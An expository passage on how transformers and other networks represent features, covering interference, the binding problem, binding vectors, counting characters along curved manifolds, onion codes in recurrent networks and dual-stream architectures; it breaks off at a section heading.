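Here ρ is the overlap of the writing directions, π is how often both features are active, and M is the average product of their sizes when both are active. Two features of size 1 that have an overlap of 0.5 and occur together once in 10,000 tokens have an effective interference of 0.00005. Two features of the same size that are always active and have an overlap of 0.05 have an effective interference of 0.05, a thousand times as much. But this average can be small even when rare errors are serious. The first pair still causes an error of 0.5 whenever both features occur.

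Topics that rarely occur together can therefore share directions with little interference, if later sublayers can filter out false readings of the absent topic. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which a model could store in the same few directions and tell apart by context. Alternatives such as French and German can also share directions, because a token rarely belongs to both.

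This doesn't help with position and part of speech, the unlike features that worried the forum's critics. Every token has both, so they are always active together, and a model has to keep their directions close to perpendicular. It has room to do so because each needs only about a dozen directions out of hundreds or thousands.

An attention head that reads position will also pick up sentiment if its reading direction overlaps with the direction in which the model writes sentiment. Position and sentiment usually have different readers, but this reduces interference only if training has also made each reader's direction nearly perpendicular to the directions the others read.

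When features are correlated, overlap between them can be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy model on real text instead of artificial features. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. When the network had to compress this list into 200 coordinates, it placed related words close together, so "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". With 800 coordinates, the clusters were weaker, but they returned when training penalised large weights.

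The penalty has this effect because sharing needs smaller weights. Giving 10,000 words directions of length about 1 and filtering out the errors with a ReLU requires a total squared length of about 10,000, while storing only the 200 strongest patterns of co-occurrence requires 200. Storing these patterns works well on average, but the model makes errors when the correlation fails. For example, a passage that mentions December but not Christmas will still get a raised reading for "Christmas".

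Clusters in real models are harder to interpret. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco lie close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. This could be the arrangement that Prieto and colleagues found, but Peng and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder mixed a shared "San Francisco" direction into each specific feature. In one of their text models, the median cosine between features for different beginnings with "a" fell from 0.144 to 0.008 when the number of features rose from about 32,000 to 131,072. Both explanations may hold, since Prieto and colleagues knew the true features of their network and found clusters in its weights without using a separate autoencoder.

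In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features took perpendicular directions when there was enough room and neighbouring directions when there was less. With even less room, the network merged two correlated features a and b into the single quantity (a + b)/√2 and discarded their difference, which no later sublayer can recover from the merged direction. I think this makes correlated features the harder case, because training favours blurring "December" and "Christmas", whereas a few directions are enough to keep position apart from part of speech.

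## Keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object

A vector can hold every feature of a scene along its own perpendicular direction and still fail to describe the scene. Take a picture of a red square and a blue circle, and add one vector for each feature:

red + square + blue + circle

A picture of a blue square and a red circle gives

blue + square + red + circle

Adding the vectors for red, square, blue and circle gives the same result for a red square and a blue circle as for a blue square and a red circle, because order and grouping make no difference to a sum. A linear readout finds both colours and both shapes in either case, but it can't recover which colour belongs to which shape because the vector doesn't contain that information. This is known as the binding problem.

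If a scene's vector is the sum of its colour and shape vectors, a red square with a blue circle has the same vector as a blue square with a red circle, so no readout can distinguish them. Eight colours and eight shapes can be paired one-to-one in 8! = 40,320 ways, all with the same sum. A wider stream or better-separated directions can reduce interference, but they can't resolve this ambiguity.

### Multiplying before adding

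The classical solution is to combine each attribute with something that identifies the object it belongs to, then add the results. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. The tensor product f ⊗ r of a filler f and a role r is the grid of numbers made by multiplying each coordinate of f by each coordinate of r. The vector for the structure is the sum of these grids.

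For a small example, let the shapes be roles and the colours fillers:

red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), square = (1, 1), circle = (1, −1)

With one row per colour coordinate, red ⊗ square has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and blue ⊗ circle has rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Taking the dot product of each row of their sum with (1, 1) and dividing by 2, its squared length, gives the colour of the square. Doing the same with (1, −1) gives the colour of the circle.

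| Scene | Rows of the sum | Colour of the square | Colour of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0), red | (0, 1), blue |
| Blue square, red circle | (1, −1) and (1, 1) | (0, 1), blue | (1, 0), red |

The two scenes now have different sums, and a linear readout recovers the pairing from either. Smolensky proved that exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, as with features in a plain sum. Using the role vectors themselves for the readout causes interference unless they are perpendicular. For instance, if two roles have equal length and are 60 degrees apart, reading the square's color gives red plus half of blue.

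The roles also have to distinguish the objects. If we bind both colours to a general role "colour" and both shapes to a general role "shape", the two scenes have the same sum again. Using shapes as roles works here, but it fails for a large red square next to a small blue one, because both sizes and both colours would be bound to "square". We can avoid this by giving each object its own role, so that red and square are bound to "object 1", and blue and circle to "object 2".

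Tensor products take up a lot of space. Two vectors of 768 coordinates have a product with 589,824, and products of products are larger still. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, keeps the length fixed by adding up the grid along its diagonals, an operation called circular convolution. For two vectors c and x with three coordinates, it gives

t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂

t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂

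t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

A similar operation on c and t returns a noisy version of x if the coordinates are random and there are enough of them. A separate "clean-up" memory then compares the result with every known item and picks the closest. Plate estimates that a vector of 512 numbers can comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. A bound pair has no more coordinates than either of its parts, so it can become a filler in another pair. For example, the vector for "Mark ate the fish" can go inside the one for "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish".

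### One vector per token

A transformer partly avoids the problem by keeping a separate vector for each token. In "The square is red. The circle is blue", attention can copy "square" to the token "red" and "circle" to the token "blue". The vector at each of those two tokens then describes only one object, so a plain sum is enough. To find the square's colour, a later head attends to a token marked "square" and copies the colour from it. The binding problem returns when the model has to gather facts about several objects in one vector.

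In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes could recover which colours went with which shapes from DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that keeps one vector for each patch of an image and a summary vector for the whole. Their images showed 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, and the probes had to identify which of 64 possible colour-shape combinations were present. The best probe on the summary vector recovered 19.4 of the 39.9 bits needed, or 48.5 per cent, while a probe that could attend to all the patches recovered 92 per cent.

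The summary vector still holds more information than a plain sum, which would show only which colours and shapes occur. Beyond what the features alone explain, a linear probe recovered only 0.3 bits about which colour went with which shape, while a quadratic probe, which can multiply pairs of coordinates, recovered 12.5 bits. If the model had stored tensor products of colour and shape, "red square" would have its own direction and the linear probe should have found it.

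A code with a role for each object would fit better. One projection of the vector would return the roles bound to red, another the roles bound to square, and their dot product would be large only if some object had both. A quadratic probe restricted to this form, with one projection per colour and one per shape, lost only 2.4 bits compared with the unrestricted version. Other codes might give the same result, and Huang and colleagues point out that their probes don't show whether the model uses the information.

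### Matching tags on separate tokens

Language models seem to mark the members of a pair with matching tags. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA 30B short texts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the stream vectors have the form

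- at "Alice": Alice + e₀, and at "France": France + a₀
- at "Bob": Bob + e₁, and at "Thailand": Thailand + a₁

The binding vectors e₀ and a₀ mark the first pair, and e₁ and a₁ mark the second, whatever the names and countries are. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose binding vector matches his.

The model adds these tags to the words instead of multiplying, so the tags work only because each token keeps its own vector. If all four vectors were summed into one, the total would contain the same words and tags regardless of who lived in France.

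To test the idea, Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the vectors of the first country from those of the second and averaged the result over 500 samples. The countries themselves cancel out, which leaves an estimate of a₁ − a₀. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should exchange the tags, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model's answer still agreed with the original text:

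| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping one set of tags reversed nearly all the answers, and swapping both sets restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. A single averaged vector worked for many different names and countries, so the tags seem to be simply added to the words.

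The tags are also separate from the tokens' positions in the text. LLaMA uses rotary position encoding, so the researchers could change a token's apparent position without editing its stream vector. Swapping the positions of the two people or countries in this way hardly changed the answers.

Tags from one task often work in another. In texts about three people, removing the tags reduced accuracy to about chance (33 per cent). Putting back tags estimated from the same task raised it to 88 per cent. Tags from texts about favourite foods gave 80 per cent, and those from texts about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent. Tags from short biographies gave only 47 per cent, perhaps because each attribute there spans many tokens.

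Feng and Steinhardt found binding vectors in all the sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models they tested, and the exchanges worked better in larger models. One exception was a multiple-choice task in which Tulu 13B stored each option's letter directly with the option's text, without a shared tag.

Training data may determine whether a model learns such tags. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. When any token could fill either role in training, swapping the average vectors for the two roles switched 98 per cent of the answers to those of the other pattern. When each token always had the same role, the swap had almost no effect, although accuracy on similar sequences stayed near its maximum. Those models could rely on the tokens themselves instead of an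 abstract role. In a second task, binding attributes to entities, more varied data again favoured binding vectors, and signs of them appeared even in networks without attention.

### Three ways to retrieve the answer

Experiments with two or three pairs don't show how models cope with longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), the lists have up to 20 groups, and models use three kinds of information to find the answer:

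- Positional: the model looks for the second group, for example, because the question is about the second group.
- Lexical: it looks for the group that contains the word in the question.
- Reflexive: it uses a pointer to the answer's own token.

The model needs the reflexive route because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" cannot attend to "tea", so its vector cannot encode what he loves. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model must first obtain a pointer to "Tim" and then use it to fetch the name.

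The researchers used pairs of texts to distinguish the three. The first text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. The second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Ann. They copied the stream vector at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The model should then answer "jam" if the vector means "second group", "ale" if it means "Ann's group", and "pie" if it points to "pie".

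In lists of 20 groups, position alone determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in Gemma 2 2B, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. For these middle groups, the model relied more on the lexical signal when the answer came last in its group and on the reflexive signal when it came first. The pattern held across nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

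"Position" here means a group's place in the list. Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors also mark that place, so the two accounts are compatible. Their work may also help explain the errors in the middle of the list. When they moved two binding vectors close together, LLaMA 13B could no longer distinguish the pairs, and a long list may force the vectors of neighbouring groups closer together.

To see whether these three signals are enough, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote the score of group i as

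score(i) = positional bell curve at i + lexical bonus if i = i_L + reflexive bonus if i = i_R

where i_L and i_R are the groups that the lexical and reflexive signals pick out. The bell curve is centred on the group that the positional signal indicates and is wider for groups in the middle. On a scale from 0 to 1, this formula's agreement with Gemma's answer probabilities after such edits was 0.95. A model that always picks the group indicated by position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving all groups equal probability. That comparison exaggerates the weakness of position, because a bell curve without the other two signals still scored between 0.69 and 0.84.

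When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this may be why models often overlook facts in the middle of long texts.

### Two facts at one token

Some sentences make it hard to keep information about different objects on separate tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, use the example "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" comes after both people and both verbs, so that one token is the natural place to store both who prepares the food and who consumes it.

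They first examined how Qwen3-32B represents a series of characters with different traits. At the tokens that describe one character, a probe could also read the previous character's trait, but along different directions. The probe's weights for "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). This resembles Smolensky's scheme, with "current" and "previous" as roles that keep two traits apart in one vector. It is not an exact tensor product, because that would preserve the similarities between traits in both roles, and the two patterns of similarity had a correlation of only 0.34.

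The model uses the copy of the previous character's trait or name only for some questions. Replacing the information about Alice at Bob's tokens changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?" It had almost no effect on whether the model reported that someone in the list was tall, or on the name it gave for the tall character. For those questions, the model used the information at Alice's own tokens.

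That may be why the sentences about food and drinks are so difficult. When asked what one of the people prepares or consumes, Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and larger open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B often answered wrongly. A model could reach even 75 per cent accuracy by storing only one fact per object and guessing the other. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person's name can hold one fact.

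Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the test, usually answered correctly, but Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine how these models do it. They might bind each person to a verb within one vector, or they might avoid the problem by storing one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop. A model that reasons in writing can also avoid the problem by restating the sentence as two sentences before answering.

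A model can also pick the wrong object for reasons outside its vectors. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes AI agents that always chose the right tool but sometimes applied it to the wrong thing, for example by emailing the wrong Alex. Some of the requests were ambiguous, such as one to delete an old launch plan when there were several. Even an agent that had paired every name and attribute correctly would have needed to ask which plan the user meant.

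## Counting characters along a curve

Sentiment varies by degree, so a model can store it as an amount along one direction. A running count of characters is harder to store this way, because later layers may have to distinguish 142 from 143 as reliably as 2 from 3. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps such a count and uses it to determine where a line of text ends. The count lies on a curve that winds through several directions of the residual stream. Researchers call such a curve or curved surface a manifold.

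### The line-breaking task

Many emails, court rulings and source files have a maximum line width. In such text, a model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. It receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token has. It has to infer the line width from earlier lines, count the characters since the last break, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word, which it also has to predict.

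Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 characters including its space and full stop, and Haiku correctly predicts a line break.

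### 150 counts in six directions

For each character count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the residual stream vectors in layer 2. Six directions capture 95 per cent of the variance among these averages, which form a twisting, helix-like curve. A linear readout predicts the count well (R² = 0.985), but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line, since a weighted sum can also rise steadily along a winding curve.

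Deleting the six-dimensional subspace in an early layer had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation within that subspace with the average activation for a different character count changed whether Haiku broke the line before "aluminum".

Normalisation is one reason to represent the count along a curve rather than a straight line. Suppose a vector holds the count in its first coordinate and a constant 10 in its second. Dividing the vector by its length leaves only its angle. Going from 10 to 11 characters changes that angle by 2.7 degrees, but going from 140 to 141 changes it by only 0.03 degrees, so the next sublayer would receive nearly identical inputs for 140 and 141. If the 150 counts were spread evenly round a circle, neighbours would always be 2.4 degrees apart. A curve in six dimensions can place them further apart.

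Each of the important attention heads in the first layer writes along a nearly straight line, and adding their outputs produces the curve. For example, if one head's output rises from 0 to 1 over the first 20 characters and then stays level, and a second head's output starts to rise at 20 along a perpendicular direction, the sum turns a corner at 20. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

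These heads estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Some of them also respond to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum example, these heads attended to it as well as the line break, and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the new line.

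### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores the line width at the tokens for earlier line breaks and the current character count at the current token, so an attention head has to compare the two. If each were a single number, the head's dot product would multiply them, and the product would grow with both numbers instead of peaking when the count approached the width.

Points on a circle make the comparison easy. Place count i at an angle of 2i degrees and width k at 2k degrees, and let the head's query and key matrices turn the count forward by 10 degrees. Their dot product is then

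cos(2(k − i) − 10)

with the angle in degrees. It reaches its maximum of 1 when five characters remain, whether the width is 50 or 80. With 30 characters remaining it is 0.64. As in rotary position encoding, the result depends only on a difference.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that align the model's curves for character count and line width. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads applies its query and key matrices, the cosine is close to 1 for pairs in which the count is slightly below the width. The head then attends strongly to the earlier line break, which signals that the end of the line is near. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this pattern.

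One such head is not enough, because its output is about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Haiku uses several heads that turn the curve by different amounts, and each is most sensitive over a different range of characters remaining. Each head's output varies almost along a single line, but their sum traces a two-dimensional curve on which each relevant number of characters remaining has a distinct position.

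### Adding the space left to the length of the next word

The last step combines the number of characters remaining, i, with the length of the likely next token, j. The model gets i from the layout of the page and j from its prediction of the text. At about 90 per cent of the model's depth, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream vectors for each value of i and each value of j from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces and were only moderately curved.

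Ignoring the curvature, let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1. The stream then contains

i·a + j·b

and a dot product with a − b gives i − j. The word fits if this is zero or more. In the aluminum example it is 8 − 10 = −2, so the line has to break. If the model stored both quantities along the same direction, it would have only their total of 18, which could also mean 12 characters remaining and a word of 6. Those two cases call for opposite decisions. This is the forum's a + b problem, and the second direction avoids it.

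This is the clearest case so far of a model benefiting from holding two unlike quantities in one vector. A later sublayer doesn't have to recover i and j separately, because a single linear readout of their sum gives the answer. The researchers fitted a plane to the averages and used it to predict line breaks in real text. It had an AUC of 0.91, which means that it ranks a place where a break follows above one where it doesn't 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku predicting the wrong next word. Words of several tokens probably need a further mechanism, which the researchers did not find.

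A similar sum appears in a task where curves seem to matter less. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B for the larger of two numbers. The model's number vectors lie on a curve, but changing a single direction was enough to alter many of its answers. An attention head copies the first number to the token of the second and adds it to the stream there:

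x = v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, f₁ and f₂ convert them into amounts, and v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions. The direction that held y₁ at its own token overlaps much more with v₂, so the head moves y₁ to a direction where it interferes less with y₂. A straight line in the plane of v₁ and v₂ separates the cases where y₁ is larger from those where y₂ is larger. Even so, the model compares the numbers in two steps. Some MLP neurons compare them within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combine the results.

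### Days on a circle and hours off it

Other curved features form closed loops. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) shows that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in order around circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use circles like these to calculate, for example, which day is two days after Monday.

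A circle takes up two directions, but its two coordinates don't count as separate features because they can't vary independently. On a unit circle, a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0. Latitude and longitude can vary independently, so they could count as two features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or into parts that never occur together.

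Engels and colleagues also reported that early hours move a day's vector towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that gave a time and a day. The time moved the vectors round the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" had a similar effect. The main direction for the time of day was at 88 degrees to the plane of the circle.

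In sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday's vector halfway towards the next day hardly changed the hour that Llama predicted. Moving it the same distance along the part of the time-of-day direction that lies outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Llama thus represents the day and the hour along separate directions and adds them, even though both are units of time.

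The circle may be mostly empty between the days. When Gupta and colleagues moved a vector steadily round the circle in layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and abruptly between days. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the vectors formed seven clusters with little between them. Moving the vector in layer 28 changed the output more smoothly. Still, a smooth curve drawn through a few averages is weak evidence that the model uses every point on it.

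### A sum whose terms are points on curves

Curved features require a small change to the account of the stream as a sum. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose an "additive mixture of manifolds":

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few concepts that are active

Each concept i has a manifold Mᵢ, and the function fᵢ maps a point mᵢ on it into the stream. For "9 o'clock on Tuesday", one term represents Tuesday as a point on the circle of days, and another represents the hour. Each manifold lies within a small subspace. If every manifold is a ray (a half-line starting at zero), each term is an amount times a fixed direction, and the formula becomes the ordinary sum of features.

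The algebra of linear readouts still applies, with subspaces in place of single directions. Suppose a stream with three coordinates holds a day at angle θ and a sentiment of size s:

x = (cos θ, sin θ, s)

The first two coordinates depend only on the day and the third only on the sentiment. Interference arises when the subspaces overlap. Bhalla and colleagues offer the formula as a model to reason with and don't claim that it fits networks exactly.

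A sparse autoencoder could represent a curve by varying the amounts of a small, fixed group of directions that span the curve's subspace, or by using many features that each respond to a short stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two. Reconstructing a curve well took many more features than its subspace has dimensions, and the features overlapped. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to a particular last digit, and so to one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade.

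Haiku's character count looks fragmented in the same way. Ten features cover the 150 counts, usually with two active at a time. For example, one responds to counts from about 35 to 55 and another to counts from about 45 to 65. Anyone who looked at only one of them would see a detector for medium-long lines and miss the curve. Fragmentation could also explain why steering with a single feature often works poorly, since adding more of one feature can push the vector off the curve instead of along it.

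Bhalla and colleagues looked for the pieces that belong together by checking which features tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This worked better than comparing the features' directions, and it revealed a previously unknown manifold for uncertainty in scientific measurements. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the autoencoder so that each unit computes a weighted sum of squared dot products. The sum x₁² + x₂² is the same everywhere on a circle around zero, so one such unit can respond to all seven days. In language models, units that combine several squares reconstructed the vectors more accurately.

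### Separating curved features from straight ones

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, tested whether straight and curved features can share a stream and still be separated. They trained a small network with 16 coordinates on two unrelated tasks. One was addition modulo 53, in which 50 + 10 gives 7 because the total starts again from zero at 53. The other was copying a list of eight numbers, most of them zero.

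The network represented the numbers for addition as points on two circles. A four-dimensional subspace held 99.5 per cent of the variance from addition, and an eight-dimensional subspace held 99.7 per cent of the variance from copying. Together the subspaces needed only 12 of the 16 dimensions, so they could be perpendicular.

The method for separating features on rays from features on circles relies on how each kind changes. When a feature on a ray becomes stronger, the vector moves in the direction it already points. When a value moves around a circle centred on zero, the vector moves at a right angle to itself. At (1, 0), for instance, a small turn moves it along (0, 1). The directions of both kinds of change form the vector's tangent space. Projecting the vector onto this space therefore keeps the parts on rays and removes the parts on circles.

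In the small network, this projection left copying almost perfect but reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the part perpendicular to the tangent space preserved addition but badly damaged copying. Real models are a harder case because they have more features than coordinates and their curves are not perfect circles centered at zero.

Mackey and colleagues applied the same split to Qwen 2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the Jacobian lens to check how highly each part of the vector ranked the expected words in six sets of prompts. In Qwen, the tangent part did better than the whole vector on five sets and equally well on the sixth, poetry. In OLMo and Llama, it did better on prompts about other languages, spelling errors and associations. Arithmetic was the main exception. The perpendicular part did better than the whole vector in OLMo, and each part alone did worse than the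 whole vector in Llama. Most of what the lens could read seems to lie along straight directions, while arithmetic depends partly on curves. They also found that the lens's readings are not fully reliable, which limits these results.

### Storing a sequence by size

A model can read a point on a curve with a few dot products. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a code that no set of dot products is enough to read. The paper studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one item at a time and keep all their memory of it in a single vector. The networks had to repeat up to nine random symbols drawn from a set of 30.

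The smallest networks gave each symbol one direction and marked its place in the sequence by size. In simplified form, they store the sequence B, A, D as

B + 0.1·A + 0.01·D

The largest term determines the first output, B. The network then receives B as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves A as the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. If A came both second and third, the amount along A's direction would be 0.11. Recovering both positions from that number takes a rounding step, like getting the tens digit out of 47.

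To find out which code a network used, the researchers edited the stored symbols in three ways and checked whether the network then produced the intended sequence. The first edit assumes that each position has its own subspace, the second that each pair of neighbouring positions does, and the third that size marks the position.

| Coordinates | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Size marks position |
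|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

All these networks, including the small ones, repeated at least 95 per cent of sequences correctly. With 30 symbols and nine positions, a separate direction for every combination would require 270 directions, but a 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 perpendicular ones. The larger networks used separate subspaces. The size-based edit probably works on them too because they process the positions one after another, a pattern that a gradual change of scale can imitate.

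A network can use direction as well as size to encode position. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied another recurrent network, an LSTM that repeats English words sound by sound. Later sounds made smaller changes to its vector, and the direction for a given sound also rotated with its position. Edits that included this rotation worked better than edits that changed only the size.

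These networks refute the claim that neural networks store every feature along its own direction, but nobody seems to have shown an onion code in a transformer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the onion code only for a GRU, and its non-linear examples from transformers include circles and spirals. The code would also be less useful in a transformer, since attention can read the third item directly from its own token instead of having to remove the first two.

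Normalisation would not rule out an onion code, because it preserves the ratio of 1 to 0.1 between the terms. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn such codes, since transformers have to fit many features into a relatively small stream, but they did not test this. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) suggests that a vector's length matters in transformers with LayerNorm, where it may reflect how deeply a word is nested in the sentence's grammar. However, that is a single property of one token, and an onion code would have to store a whole sequence, with each item at a different size.

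## Architectures that keep the contributions apart

If adding everything into one vector were a serious fault, transformers that avoid it should predict text better. Researchers have built several designs that keep the outputs of different layers at least partly separate, and some of the largest open models of 2026 use them.

### Joining every output end to end

DenseNet, an image-recognition network, gives each layer the outputs of all earlier layers joined end to end. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, write the input to layer l as

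hₗ = ConvPool([h₁; f₁(h₁); …; fₗ₋₁(hₗ₋₁)])

Here h₁ is the embedding, fᵢ is the function that layer i computes, and semicolons denote concatenation. ConvPool is a pooling step followed by a convolution.

The same design would take far more memory and parameters in a language model. GPT-2 small would have to keep its embedding and 24 sublayer outputs apart, which takes 25 × 768 = 19,200 numbers per token instead of 768. The last MLP would read 24 vectors instead of one. Across all the sublayers, the matrices that read from the stream would grow from about 50 million parameters to about 620 million, five times the size of the whole original model.

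Even if a transformer concatenated its layers' outputs instead of adding them, the first matrix multiplication would still produce a sum, as it does when a model concatenates word and position vectors at the input. The extra parameters would only give each output its own matrix.

### Two streams in a small language model

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) split the residual stream in two by the type of sublayer that writes to it. The token stream starts as the word embeddings, and only attention adds to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the MLPs add to it. They trained models of at most 29 million parameters on school texts about mathematics, science and reading.

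They also tried restricting how attention heads exchange information. The strictest version gives each head its own block of coordinates and lets nothing pass between blocks, even in the MLPs. A milder version lets information pass between blocks in attention, but only through a single learned weight for each pair of heads.

| Experiment | Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Streams | One stream | 2.58 |
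| Streams | Two streams | 2.67 |
| Streams | Two streams, token stream fixed at the word embeddings | 2.66 |
| Heads | Unrestricted exchange | 2.42 |
| Heads | One weight per pair of heads in attention | 2.48 |
| Heads | Blocks isolated in attention only | 2.50 |
| Heads | Blocks isolated in attention and MLPs | 2.62 |

Separating the streams raised the loss by about 3 per cent. In a second experiment, limiting the exchange between heads to one weight per pair raised the loss by 2.5 per cent, and isolating the heads completely raised it by about 8 per cent. Kerce and Fox call the baseline for this experiment, a model with unrestricted exchange, a standard transformer, but it already had two streams. The increases from restricting the heads are therefore in addition to the increase from separating the streams. The losses in the two experiments are not comparable because the vocabularies and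 training lengths differed.

The separation is also only partial. Queries, keys and MLPs read the sum of the two streams, while values come from the token stream alone. This gives attention a cleaner vector to copy from, but it also stops attention from copying anything an MLP wrote. If MLP outputs seriously obscured the rest of the stream, the cleaner vector should have made up for that restriction, but in these models it did not.

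After training, Kerce and Fox removed one stream at a time. Removing the context stream raised the loss by 9.5 per cent, so the model can still predict text moderately well without the MLPs' direct contributions. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36 per cent, but this is poor evidence that attention matters more than the MLPs, because the token stream also contains the word embeddings.

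The design is meant to make models easier to interpret, and it has some success. In a model with isolated attention heads, one head attended most strongly to the right antecedent of a pronoun or description in 48.3 per cent of cases. In the model with unrestricted exchange, this ability was spread over several heads, each correct in 25 to 30 per cent of cases.

### A sum that grows with depth

Designers of large models instead object that the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so each new contribution makes up a smaller part of the total.

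Because of normalisation, the length of a sublayer's output depends on its weights and hardly at all on how long the stream has become. Suppose that each output has length s. After k outputs, the stream's length is

s√k if the outputs are perpendicular

sk if they all point the same way

The next output is then only 1/√k or 1/k as long as the stream, which is 14 per cent or 2 per cent for the last of 54 sublayers. A late sublayer can keep its influence only by learning to write larger vectors, which makes the stream grow even faster. Chen and colleagues call this dilution. They describe the growth as proportional to depth and note that deleting many layers from a trained model often does little harm.

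In GPT-2 XL, the length of the residual stream vector grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, almost a fivefold increase. The value and output matrices of the attention heads grow at about the same rate, so training has built the growth into the weights.

This may be partly useful. A model can cancel an early signal it no longer uses by writing the signal's exact negative, as the attention heads in GELU-4L do. It can also make later outputs larger, so that the old signal shrinks when the vector is normalised. The second method is easier because it doesn't require a precise match, but it shrinks every early signal, including those that later layers still use.

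Dilution also has little to do with adding unlike things. It would happen even if every sublayer wrote the same kind of information.

### Several parallel streams

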